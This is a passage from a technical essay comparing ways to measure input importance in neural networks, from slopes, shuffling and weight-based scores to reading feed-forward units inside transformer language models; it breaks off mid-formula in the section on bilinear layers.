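S_in is the slope of the output with respect to x_i at case n, and N is the number of cases. The squared RMS slope equals the squared mean slope plus the squared standard deviation of the slope. An input therefore has a large RMS slope if its effect is strong on average or varies a lot from case to case.

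One example in *NeuralSens* is a network with three inputs and ten hidden units. The simulated target is x1² − 0.5 · x2 plus a little noise, so x3 has no effect. The slope of x1² is 2 · x1, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when x1 is standard normal. The network's slopes for x1 were close to this, with a mean of about 0 and a standard deviation of about 2. The mean and standard deviation were about −0.5 and 0 for x2, and −0.003 and 0.03 for x3. Ranking the inputs by mean slope alone would put x1 with the useless x3, while ranking them by RMS slope puts x1 first.

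An input's effect can also change sign in real data. In Madrid, electricity demand falls as winter days get warmer, because people need less heating, but rises with temperature in summer, when they run air conditioners. In a network that predicts daily demand, the slope with respect to temperature changes sign with the seasons.

Averaging over several outputs can also cancel real effects. In a classifier for three species of iris, the mean slopes of the three outputs with respect to petal length were −0.07, −0.10 and 0.21. Their average is 0.01, which makes petal length look unimportant, but the average of the three RMS slopes is 0.23, the largest for any input.

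Slopes measure importance by how much the output changes when an input changes. They require a set of cases but no correct answers. In the timing tests in *NeuralSens*, Garson's score and the connection-weight score were the fastest measures because they don't use the data. The time for slopes grew with the number of cases and hidden units, but the extra time is small for a network with a few dozen units.

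A slope describes only a very small change, so it can mislead when an input moves in jumps. Suppose a binary input enters a logistic unit with weight 20 and bias −10, and the output weight is 1. The slope is about 0.0009 whether the input is 0 or 1, because the unit is saturated at both values. Yet going from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.9999. For a binary input, it is better to switch the value and record the change in output.

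*NeuralSens* also states that slopes do not depend on the training run, provided the network predicts accurately enough. In its test, 50 networks of each size started from different random weights, and the slopes hardly varied once the networks had enough hidden units. But the simulated inputs were unrelated to one another, and when inputs are correlated, equally accurate networks can have very different slopes. This may partly explain why slopes varied so much between training runs in de Oña and Garrido's bus survey, where ratings of different aspects of the service could easily be correlated.

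### Noise, shuffling and fixed values

The perturbation measure adds random noise to one input and records the rise in error. If the noise has a small standard deviation δ and the network fits well, the mean squared error rises by roughly δ² · RMS_i², so the measure ranks inputs in the same order as their RMS slopes do. Larger noise can reveal an input's effect beyond a flat part of the curve, but the ranking may then depend on δ, which the analyst has to choose.

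Permutation avoids that choice by shuffling the values of a single input among the cases and leaving everything else in place. The resulting increase in prediction error measures how much this particular network's accuracy depends on that input. In a linear model with standardised, uncorrelated inputs, shuffling x_i raises the mean squared error by 2β_i², twice as much as replacing x_i by its mean. The method requires the correct answers and one pass through the data for each shuffle of each input.

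The importance an input gets from shuffling depends on which data are shuffled. Linden and Yarnold (2019), in *Multi-Layer Perceptron Neural Net Model Identifies Effect in Random Data*, fitted a network to 1,000 cases with ten inputs made of random numbers. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.724 on the training cases and 0.507 in cross-validation, which tests a network on cases left out of its training. Shuffling an input among the training cases could therefore lower the AUC a good deal and make a column of random numbers look important. Shuffling it among new cases would lower accuracy very little, because the network does barely better than guessing on them.

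Correlated inputs cause a more stubborn problem, because shuffling creates cases that could never occur. Suppose two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the right answer is x1, and the network computes

y = x1 + 10 · max(0, x1 − x2 − 2)

In real cases the difference between the inputs has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the ReLU unit practically never switches on and x2 has no effect on any prediction. Shuffling x2 raises that standard deviation to 1.41. The unit then switches on in about 8% of cases, and the mean squared error rises by 5.7, compared with a rise of 2 from shuffling x1 in the plain formula y = x1. Training doesn't prevent such a unit, because it causes no errors on the training data. The slope in x2 is zero at every real case, so slopes measure the importance of x2 better than shuffling does here. Shuffling strongly correlated inputs together also helps, because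 it keeps each pair of values intact.

A partial dependence curve shows how the average prediction changes as an input is set to one value after another, with the same value used in every case. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* scores a continuous input by the standard deviation of this curve, since an input with a flat curve has little effect on average. This method can also create impossible cases, and it misses effects whose direction depends on another input. If y = x1 · x2 and the inputs are independent with mean zero, both curves are flat, although shuffling either input would make the predictions much worse. A curve with k values requires k passes through the data for each input.

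Ablation fixes an input at one value, usually its mean, in every case. It needs only one pass per input, and it distinguishes the two earlier networks with the same path products, because fixing x1 changes the output of the network that computes |x1| but has no effect on the other. However, an input's mean may be unlikely to occur with the values of the other inputs, and for a binary input it is not a possible value.

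None of these tests shows whether another input could replace the one being scored. Finding out requires retraining the network without that input. In *Evaluating Feature Importance Estimates*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) used retraining to test importance scores for deep networks. They removed the share of inputs that a score ranked highest, trained a new network and measured the loss of accuracy. Several scores were worse than random selection at finding inputs that a network cannot do without.

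Removing inputs and retraining gives low marks to anything replaceable, such as either of the two thermometers.

| Measure | What it tells us | Correct answers needed? | Work for p inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slopes | How the output responds to small changes | No | One forward and one backward pass |
| Partial dependence | How the average output responds over a range | No | p · k passes for k values |
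| Noise or shuffling | How far this network's accuracy depends on the input | Yes | p passes for each repeat |
| Fixing at the mean | How far this network's accuracy depends on the input | Yes | p passes |
| Retraining | How well a new network can manage without the input | Yes | p new networks, preferably several times |

Fixing and shuffling can also measure the change in the output instead of the error. In that case they need no correct answers.

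### Weight size and the ablation of hidden units

Ablating a hidden unit raises the same question of replacement. Suppose two units both detect a pattern, and either is enough to get every decision right. Removing both reduces the network's accuracy to chance, which is 50%. Removing only one leaves every decision right, so testing the units one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Shapley values, the game theory rule behind SHAP, deal with this by adding the units back in every possible order and averaging what each one contributes. Whichever unit comes first adds 50 percentage points of accuracy and the other adds nothing, so each gets a score of 25 points. The number of combinations doubles with every extra unit, so for a layer of 200 units one can only estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

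Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* to test whether hidden units with large weights are important. They trained networks with one hidden layer to recognise handwritten digits, with a penalty on absolute weights (L1), weight decay (L2) or no penalty. Every version was more than 90% accurate. They then compared each unit's Shapley value with the average size of the weights into and out of it.

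Without a penalty, the two were almost uncorrelated in networks of up to about 50 units, roughly the number needed for the task. The correlation rose in larger networks. With a penalty, especially L1, it was high at every size.

In networks with 200 hidden units, removing the 40 most important units reduced accuracy to chance if training had included a penalty, but only to about 50% if it had not. Removing the other 160 made no difference to the networks trained with a penalty and slightly harmed the one trained without. Dixit and colleagues suggest that every unit contributes in a small network trained without a penalty, so the size of a unit's weights indicates little about its importance, while a penalty shrinks the weights of unnecessary units.

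If the units are ReLUs, there may be a second reason, because rescaling a unit changes its average weight size and only a penalty limits such rescaling. The result is therefore a good argument against judging units by average weight size, but it doesn't show that a measure unaffected by rescaling, such as R_j, would do equally badly.

### The dispute over which weight score is more accurate

The first comparisons of importance scores used field data. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (2003), Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods on ecological data and preferred the one based on slopes. The weight-based method ranked the inputs reasonably well but was unstable.

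Olden, Joy and Death objected that nobody knows the true importance of the inputs in field data, so comparing methods on such data cannot show which is right. For *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, they simulated data with known relations and measured how similar each method's ranking was to the true one. The connection-weight score had an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods ranged from 0.28 to 0.74, with Garson's the lowest. It was also the only method that consistently ranked all the inputs correctly, while the others identified the few most important inputs at best.

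Eleven years later, a simulation in the same journal reached the opposite conclusion. *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables* (Fischer, 2015) found Garson's method preferable to the connection-weight score in every simulated sample, and argued that most earlier comparisons shared methodological weaknesses.

Both studies used simulated data, so field data cannot explain the disagreement. One conjecture is that signed sums do well when every input's effect goes in one direction, and absolute sums do well when some effects rise and then fall. The two networks with the same path products showed that the mechanism is real, and the iris classifier from *NeuralSens* gives the conjecture some support. For one species, the mean slopes, which cancel when an effect reverses, resembled the connection-weight scores, while the RMS slopes, which do not cancel, resembled Garson's.

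The signed sum can fail even when each effect runs in a single direction. In the time series that Kingston and colleagues simulated, every effect was linear, yet the connection-weight score ranked two irrelevant lags highest in the larger network.

The two studies may also have tested different versions of Garson's score. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, present the output-weighted version as Garson's and say it places more emphasis on the hidden-to-output weights. A study that used the version without those weights would have put Garson's score at a disadvantage whenever some hidden units affected the output more strongly than others.

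A third possibility is that the studies defined true importance differently. The choice of definition can easily determine which score performs best, even when the formula behind the data is known exactly.

### One formula, several true rankings

A test problem from *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* makes this concrete. The data have ten independent inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the target is

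y = 10 · sin(π · x1 · x2) + 20 · (x3 − 0.5)² + 10 · x4 + 5 · x5 + noise

The inputs x6 to x10 have no effect. The effect of x3 falls and then rises, and the effects of x4 and x5 are straight lines. Because the formula is known, we can work out what each measure would give for a network that had learned it perfectly:

| | x1 and x2, each | x3 | x4 | x5 | x6 to x10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | 6.4 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
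| RMS slope | 12.3 | 11.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of partial dependence | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling | 13.0 | 4.4 | 16.7 | 4.2 | 0 |

x3 is as unimportant as the noise inputs by mean slope, but more important than x4 by RMS slope, because its curve is steep near both ends. x4 ranks first by shuffling, with x3 far behind, because the steep ends of x3's curve do not add up to a large change over the whole range. Every row is correct, but each measures a different kind of importance. A study that used mean slopes as the known answer would therefore favour a score with signs, while one that used RMS slopes would favour a score that ignores them.

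The network in the paper had eight hidden units and a little weight decay, and was trained on 500 cases. In cross-validation it explained 94% of the variance, and noise limits any model to about 96%. Both weight scores still misranked some inputs. Garson's score ranked the noise input x8 above the real input x5, and the connection-weight score ranked the noise input x10 above the real input x2. Ranking by the standard deviation of partial dependence put the five real inputs first.

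These mistakes do not fit the conjecture about direction very well. It predicts that the connection-weight score will be wrong for x3, where the fall and the rise cancel exactly. But raising x2 increases the target in about 85% of cases, and its mean slope is larger than that of x5, so cancellation is a poor explanation for x2 ranking below noise. The conjecture may still explain part of the disagreement between the 2004 and 2015 studies.

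The partial dependence scores used the same network and show that it had learned which inputs mattered, so the errors came from reading its weights. The result is weak evidence of how often weight scores fail, because it comes from a single network and the paper was proposing the method that performed best. But it shows that they can fail on a network that predicts almost as well as possible.

### Other comparisons

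Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, tested a method close to permutation, randomising one input at a time. Their simulated data included linear relations, nonlinear relations and correlated inputs. The method ranked the inputs correctly on every data set and matched or outperformed the connection-weight score. They were testing their own method, but the result is what one would expect, because randomising an input automatically takes account of the biases and activation functions. The method also works for any architecture.

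Papadokonstantakis, Lygeros and Jacobsson (2006), in *Comparison of recent methods for inference of variable influence in neural networks*, compared methods on artificial and real data. One method analysed the weights, and another left out inputs one after another by setting their weights to zero. These two generally disagreed with automatic relevance determination, a Bayesian method that learns during training how strongly to shrink each input's weights. The disagreement remained with larger data sets, although the networks were about equally accurate. A method from information theory gave results similar to the first two, but its performance deteriorated more as the number of inputs grew.

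Agreement between a weight score and an ablation test is encouraging because they use different information. The Bayesian method may have given a different result because it shrinks each input separately, which leads to a different network. In that case, each result could be correct for its own network.

Mak and Blanning found a similar split between networks and other models. Their score is essentially the connection-weight score corrected for each hidden unit's average slope, as derived earlier. They applied it to a network that predicts whether a firm should launch a product, using the judgements of 36 business students with some work experience. Their score, Garson's and a version of the connection-weight score ranked the firm's position in its industry first, while logistic regression, discriminant analysis and a decision-tree method ranked expected growth in demand first.

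The three network scores all describe the same network, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. The data came from opinions with no known answer, so the study cannot show which ranking was right.

Correlated inputs make it harder to design a fair test. *Collinearity*, a review with a simulation study, compared methods on five relations and eight levels of correlation. It also describes a demanding check in which a model learns from strongly correlated inputs and then predicts new data where the inputs are uncorrelated. A model that relied on the wrong member of a correlated pair would predict well only while the two inputs stayed correlated. This check tests the model's formula directly, without importance scores, but it is usually possible only with simulated data.

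*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025) addresses the problem during training by giving some cases more weight than others. Its simulations for networks use 1,000 inputs and 50,000 cases, which is closer to the size of many current data sets than the examples above are.

### A full-size weight on an input without any signal

A score can describe the network correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Haufe and colleagues gave the standard example in a 2014 paper about linear models of brain recordings.

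Suppose a microphone in front of a speaker picks up speech and the hum of a fan, and a second microphone beside the fan picks up only the hum. If the hum is equally loud in both recordings, then

x1 = speech + hum

x2 = hum

speech = x1 − x2

The best predictor of the speech gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of −1. The second microphone's recording, x2, contains no speech, but its weight is equal in magnitude to that of x1 because the network subtracts x2 to remove the hum from x1. The minus sign therefore does not mean that the hum makes people speak more quietly.

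If speech and hum are independent and both have a standard deviation of 1, the measures give these results:

| | x1, near the speaker | x2, near the fan |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | −1 |
| Weight times standard deviation | 1.41 | −1 |
| Rise in mean squared error after shuffling | 4 | 2 |
| Mean squared error after retraining without it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with the speech | 0.71 | 0 |

With both microphones the error is zero, so every row except the last shows that x2 is important. This result is right if the aim is to predict the speech. Without x2, the best prediction is half of x1, which has an error of 0.5. The louder the hum, the more the second microphone helps. If the hum has a standard deviation of 3, losing x2 raises the error from 0 to 0.9, almost as much as losing both microphones.

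Running the network cannot fix the problem, because the network does depend on x2. To find which inputs contain the speech, one has to examine directly how each input relates to the target. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed converting the weights into a pattern that shows how strongly the predicted signal appears in each input. With one output, the pattern is proportional to each input's covariance with the output, which here is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2.

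Covariance can miss a nonlinear relation. It would be zero for an input whose effect falls and then rises symmetrically, like x3 in the test problem. A safer check is to train a small network on that input alone and see whether the network predicts better than a constant.

The distinction matters for biology, where people often read importance scores as lists of genes to investigate. *engGNN* (2026), a network that classifies diseases from molecular measurements, extends the connection-weight score to data arranged as graphs and offers the scores as support for biological discovery. It standardises the inputs first so that the weights are comparable, but a gene unrelated to the disease can still receive a large weight. Suppose one gene's activity reflects only how long a sample was in storage, and storage also distorts the measurement of a gene involved in the disease. The network may give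 the first gene a large weight to correct the measurement of the second, and a laboratory that followed the ranking would spend time investigating the first gene.

Correlation can be high for an input that the network ignores. It also doesn't show that the input causes anything. For example, the greenness of leaves can correlate with the size of the harvest without affecting it.

### Which test to run

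Reading the weights is enough to answer a few questions about a network with one hidden layer. For most others it is a quick first look, and the right follow-up test depends on the question. For a single prediction, for example, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* describes a version of the connection-weight score that multiplies the score by the input's value in that case. This version still counts saturated units in full, and changing the input to see how the prediction changes takes hardly any longer.

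| Question | Are the weights enough? | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Can this input affect the output at all? | Yes, if all its first-layer weights and any direct weight to the output are exactly zero, since it then cannot | Otherwise, vary the input over its range in real cases |
| Does the output rise or fall with the input? | Yes, if none of its path products has the opposite sign to the others | Otherwise, plot the slopes against the input's value |
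| Which input moves the output most? | Only in special cases, such as a linear network with standardised inputs | RMS slopes, or switching the value for a binary input |
| Why did this case get this prediction? | No | Change one input at a time in that case, to values that could occur |
| Which inputs does this network's accuracy depend on? | No | Shuffle each input on held-out data, with correlated inputs together |
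| Could we stop measuring this input? | No, unless its weights are all zero | Retrain without it |
| Does the network need this hidden unit? | No, unless its outgoing weights are all zero | Fix it at its mean, alone and together with similar units |
| Would another training run give the same ranking? | No | Retrain from different starting weights and compare |
| Does this input carry information about the outcome by itself? | No | Train a model on that input alone |
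| Would changing it in the world change the outcome? | No | An experiment, or a causal analysis of the data |

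## Reading feed-forward layers inside language models

Language models contain feed-forward layers with thousands of hidden units each. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that these layers hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters. The formula for a layer is nearly the same as for the small networks above, but its inputs and outputs no longer have names such as height or crop yield.

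### Where the layer sits

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, predicts the next token of a text. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and we will call them all words. At each position in the text, the model keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the model that Geva and colleagues examined, each vector has 1,024 entries. Attention layers pass information between positions. They alternate with feed-forward layers, which work on each position's vector separately.

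A feed-forward layer adds its output to the vector it received:

x_new = x + c + Σ_j s(b_j + w_j · x) · v_j

Here w_j is the list of input-to-hidden weights of unit j, v_j is the list of its hidden-to-output weights, and c is the list of output biases. The dot product w_j · x multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The residual stream is the vector to which the layers keep adding.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row e_w for each word w. The result e_w · x is the word's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If nothing later in the model interferes, unit j changes the score of word w by

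s(a_j) · (e_w · v_j)

The second factor depends only on the weights, so we can compute it for every word in the vocabulary and see which words the unit promotes and which it suppresses.

The individual weights are much harder to read. Rotating all the vectors and weight lists in the same way changes nearly every weight but leaves every dot product the same, so (apart from some details of normalisation) the model makes the same predictions. The word scores e_w · v_j are dot products and also stay the same, so they are better to read than the entries of v_j.

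### A vocabulary of three words

Suppose the vector has two entries and the vocabulary is "tea", "milk" and "train". One ReLU unit has input weights (1, 1), bias −1.5 and output weights (2, −1), and the current vector is (1, 1). The unit's pre-activation is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it adds 0.5 × (2, −1) to the vector, which becomes (2, 0.5).

| | tea | milk | train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row of the unembedding matrix | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
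| Dot product with the unit's input weights | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dot product with the unit's output weights | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Score before the unit acts | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Change in score | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability before | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| Probability after | 81.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% |

The second row suggests that the unit responds when the vector already points towards "tea" or "milk", and the third row suggests that it then favours "tea". With the vector (1, −1), the pre-activation is −1.5, so the unit adds nothing.

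The unit raises the score of "milk" but lowers its probability, because the score of "tea" rises more. Adding the same list to every row of the unembedding matrix could turn the 1 for "milk" into a negative number without changing any probability, because of the softmax shift described earlier. Subtracting the average row from every row before reading signs is therefore safer.

### Memories made of keys and values

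Geva and colleagues describe each hidden unit as a memory. Its input weights are a key that matches certain texts, and its output weights are the value it adds when a text matches. They tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 ReLU units per layer, trained on Wikipedia articles.

For the input side, the researchers used training examples instead of trying to read the weights. They sampled ten units per layer, found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each unit most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every unit, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. In the lower layers, the texts often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes", while in the higher layers they shared a topic, such as television shows.

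To test the output side, the researchers compared each unit's highest-scoring word with the word that followed the text that activated the unit most. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for a word picked at random. The test is strict because it allows only one text and one word per unit, but most units showed no visible link between the texts that activate them and their highest-scoring word.

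The low rate in the early layers may be an artifact of the reading method. Multiplying v_j by the unembedding matrix assumes that directions in the vector mean the same thing in layer 3 as after the last layer, which Geva and colleagues themselves call a naive assumption.

A prediction also rarely comes from one unit. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's summed output was not the top word of any single unit.

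In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) had annotators look for shared themes in the 30 highest-scoring words of each sampled unit. In the Wikipedia model, 55% of these words belonged to a theme, compared with 23% for random vectors with similar statistics. In GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, the figures were 37% and 16%. People evidently find some themes in noise, so only the difference is evidence that the units' themes are real. For themes of meaning rather than grammar, the GPT-2 figures were 25% and 4%. The gap was about the same in percentage points, but the random vectors produced hardly any such themes.

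The 2022 paper also concludes that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting words. In a larger GPT-2, the ten strongest units in a layer gave an average score of 1.3 to a word that had just taken first place and would keep it, and 0.1 to a word that had just lost first place. The losing words apparently fell because others rose more. But the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so the gap between 1.3 and 0.1 is better evidence than the near-zero score.

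The researchers also tested whether the readings could predict the effect of changing the model. From the word lists, they picked ten GPT-2 units that seemed to promote polite or safe language, and held their activations at 3 while the model continued prompts chosen to provoke offensive text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Ten units picked by an automatic toxicity grader lowered it only to 52.7%, so forcing on an arbitrary ten units probably would not have worked as well.

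The intervention raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 21.7 to 25.3. The test also shows what the units do when forced to a high activation, which they may seldom reach in ordinary use.

### Sorting units by the shape of their effect

Nobody can inspect the word lists of every unit in a large model. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, therefore sorted units by three statistics of their word scores. Variance measures the spread of the scores, skew shows whether the extreme scores lie on the high or the low side, and kurtosis measures how extreme they are compared with the rest. These are the values for some invented units and a vocabulary of 1,000 words:

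| Effect on the word scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 words by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lowers 10 words by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Raises 500 words by 1 and lowers 500 by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Normally distributed, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

Gurnee and colleagues call units like the first three prediction, suppression and partition neurons. One prediction neuron raises the scores of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of words containing an opening bracket, and a partition neuron separates words that begin with a space from those that do not. Adding a constant to all of a unit's scores does not change any of the three statistics, so this classification avoids the zero-point problem.

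In five GPT-2 models trained from different starting weights, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle layer onwards. In the last layers, suppression neurons suddenly became more common than prediction neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in five models from another family, Pythia. They therefore amend the earlier claim about promotion to say that late layers both promote and suppress.

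A neuron that suppresses years is far more active when the next word is a year. Someone who looked only at when it is active would probably conclude that it promotes years. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and correct an overconfident prediction.

The same paper compared activations over 100 million words of text to measure how many units recur from one training run to the next. Only 1% to 5% of units had a close counterpart in the other models. Those units tended to have large weights and strongly negative hidden biases, so they were seldom active. Most of those in later layers fell into one of the three classes, but the classes don't cover the great majority of a model's units.

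### Gated units

GPT-2's activation function, GELU, never goes far below zero. An active unit therefore adds its output weights with a known sign. Most current models use gated units instead. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted kind, with Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen3 as examples. A SwiGLU unit has two lists of input weights, the gate weights g_j and the linear weights w_j, and its activation is

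Swish(g_j · x) · (w_j · x), where Swish(a) = a / (1 + e^(−a))

Swish is close to a for large positive a and close to 0 for large negative a, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign. If the unit in the toy example were gated but kept its output weights, the same weights could promote "tea" or suppress it:

| Gate weights · x | Linear weights · x | Activation | Change for tea | Change for milk | Change for train |
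|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.76 | 7.05 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| 2 | −1 | −1.76 | −7.05 | −1.76 | 5.28 |
| −1 | 1 | −0.27 | −1.08 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.27 | 1.08 | 0.27 | −0.81 |

The output weights alone cannot settle which case is typical, because their sign is arbitrary. Reversing the signs of w_j and v_j together gives

Swish(g_j · x) · (−w_j · x) · (−v_j) = Swish(g_j · x) · (w_j · x) · v_j

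for every x, so the model computes the same thing while every word score of the unit changes sign. The same argument allows multiplying w_j by any number k other than zero and dividing v_j by k. The size of a gated unit's word scores is therefore arbitrary as well, as it is for a ReLU unit.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a unit in OLMo-7B whose output weights point away from the word "when". At its strongest activations, the unit promotes "when", because those activations are negative and a negative activation times a negative score is positive. The largest negative activation in the sample was −6.14, compared with 2.67 for the largest positive one. Reading the weights as in GPT-2 would miss this and label the unit a suppressor of "when".

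To guess the usual sign from the weights, they use the cosine between g_j and w_j, which is the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. When the gate is open, the linear factor tends to be positive if the two lists point the same way and negative if they point in opposite directions. Multiplying the word scores by the sign of this cosine gives a reading that the flip doesn't change.

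The rule gives the right answer for the "when" unit, whose cosine is −0.45. It does less well on another unit in the same model, whose output weights point away from "again". That unit's cosine is −0.72, so the rule predicts that its activations are mostly negative and that it promotes "again". In fact the unit is often positive, and its largest activation, 5.12, suppresses the word. Gerstner and Schütze do not put much trust in the rule. In the models they examined, most of these cosines are near zero, where the sign means little.

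They learn more by comparing what a unit responds to with what it adds, using the cosine between w_j and v_j. The flip does not change this cosine, because both lists change sign. If the cosine is clearly positive, the unit tends to strengthen a direction already present in the vector, which they call enrichment. If it is clearly negative, the unit tends to weaken that direction, which they call depletion. They add "conditional" when the gate weights point in a different direction, since the unit then acts only if that second direction is also present.

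In all 12 models studied, the median cosine was positive in the early and middle layers and negative in the last ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all units had output weights clearly aligned with one of their input lists, and over 80% of those were conditional enrichment units. Computing the cosines took less than a minute per model, while recording when the units of one model were active took about 25 hours.

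These results describe the geometry of the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze had not yet tested by ablation whether the enrichment units do what their name suggests. They note that in GPT-2 the units with opposed input and output weights are mostly in early layers, the reverse of what they found in gated models, so conclusions about older models may not apply to gated ones.

A unit's two lists of input weights are usually nearly perpendicular, yet in many of their case studies both correspond to the same idea, which they call double checking. If the gate weights are (1, 0) and the linear weights are (0, 1), the unit's output is strongly positive only when both entries of the input vector are positive, so the unit responds to a narrower range of vectors than it would if the lists were identical. Reading only one list therefore makes the unit look less selective than it is.

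### What happens to a unit's output later in the model

The word-score reading treats a unit as if it acted directly on the prediction. This is nearly right in the last layer, but an earlier unit's contribution passes through all the layers above it. In the toy example, a later unit with output weights (−2, 1) and an activation of 0.5 would cancel the first unit's contribution, but the first unit would still have a score of 4 for "tea".

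Some units seem to exist for their effect on later layers. Attention layers consist of several heads, each with its own weights that determine which earlier words it draws on. A head that directs all its attention to the first position of the text usually adds very little, so it is effectively switched off. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied units' output weights by the weights of individual heads to predict which units would push a head into this state.

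They then tested the prediction by ablation. They took the highest-scoring unit in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 and deleted its contribution to that head's input alone. On inputs where the unit was active, the deletion made the head pay less attention to the first position and increased its output, as the weights had implied. The paper gives five more examples. The weight reading and the ablation agree here only because the researchers multiplied by the right later weights. The unit's word scores would not have revealed its effect on the head.

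Normalisation is a further complication, because the model rescales the whole vector to a standard size before computing the final word scores. Whatever one unit adds therefore changes the weight of everything else in the vector. Suppose the toy vector has a third entry that no word's row uses. The vector (2, 0, 0), divided by the root mean square of its entries, gives "tea" a probability of 84.6%. If a unit adds 4 to the third entry, the rescaled vector gives "tea" 64.1%, "milk" 29.6% and "train" 6.3%. The unit lowers the probability of "tea" without changing the order of the words, even though its own word scores are all zero.

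Gurnee and colleagues found a unit like this, which they call an entropy neuron, in the last layer of a GPT-2 model. Its weights were among the largest in the model, yet its word scores varied less than those of any other unit. When they fixed its activation at higher and higher values, the rank of the correct word hardly changed, but the probabilities became more even. In some cases a higher activation made the model more confident instead, so the mechanism may be more complicated than the toy example.

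### Several meanings in one unit

Many units respond to, or promote, several unrelated things, which a list of top words can hide. For example, if a unit gives ten chess terms a score of 5 and ten cooking terms a score of 2, its top ten words will all be chess terms.

A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Training one takes a lot of text. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the gain over reading the units themselves is small.

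*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits up the weights of a single unit without running the model. The method looks for a direction that is close to the unit's weight list and whose word scores have high kurtosis, meaning it affects a few words strongly and the rest hardly at all. It then hides those words and searches again, 50 times for each list.

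To check the directions, the researchers had a language model describe each one and write some texts that fitted the description and some that did not. A direction passed if the unit was significantly more active on the fitting texts. They tested 100 random units in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Between 46% and 71% of the directions passed, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for directions from sparse autoencoders and 17% to 25% for a random baseline.

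The descriptions were based on texts that activated each direction as well as on its top words, so the pass rates do not measure the weights alone. A comparison on Gemma-2 gives better evidence about ordinary word lists. In that comparison, a method that took the top words of a unit's weights, hid them and then took the next ones did no better than chance.

Removing one direction from a unit's weights is a finer kind of ablation than removing the unit. For a direction u of length 1, the new weights are

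w − (w · u) · u

Avrahamy and colleagues report that this disabled only the matching part of the unit's behaviour, such as its response to one topic or its promotion of one concept. The result supports the view that a single unit can do several separable jobs, in which case one label for the whole unit will sometimes be wrong.

### When ablation and the word scores disagree

Ablation measures how much the model's predictions depend on a unit. A unit's importance may not match how clear its word list is. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) ablated units that recur across five separately trained models and found that the prediction error rose significantly. Units in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the predicted probabilities. In the early layers of the Wikipedia model, a unit's top words had almost no connection with the texts that activated it, so word scores may be least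 informative about some of the most important units.

Ablating one unit can also change what others do. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied units that help language models judge whether a statement is true. Some had readable labels related to truth but contributed nothing to the verdict in the intact model, or worked against it. Ablating a core unit made these secondary units contribute, and stronger ablation made them contribute more. One, labelled "yes/true", did so for true statements, but its contribution reversed on false ones when the ablation was strong.

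Ablating the core unit changed the secondary units' activations, which depend on everything earlier in the model, but not their weights. This explains how a word list can be right about what a unit would promote and still be wrong about whether the unit matters in the intact model. Ablating the core unit also understates its usual contribution, because other units partly replace it.

### Bilinear layers

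Some researchers have changed the layer itself to make its weights easier to read. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without Swish, so each unit's activation is simply (g_j · x) · (w_j · x). Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, use the fact that this is a sum of products of pairs of inputs. For a word with row e, or any other output direction, the layer's contribution is

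Σ_i Σ_k Q_ik · x_i · x_k

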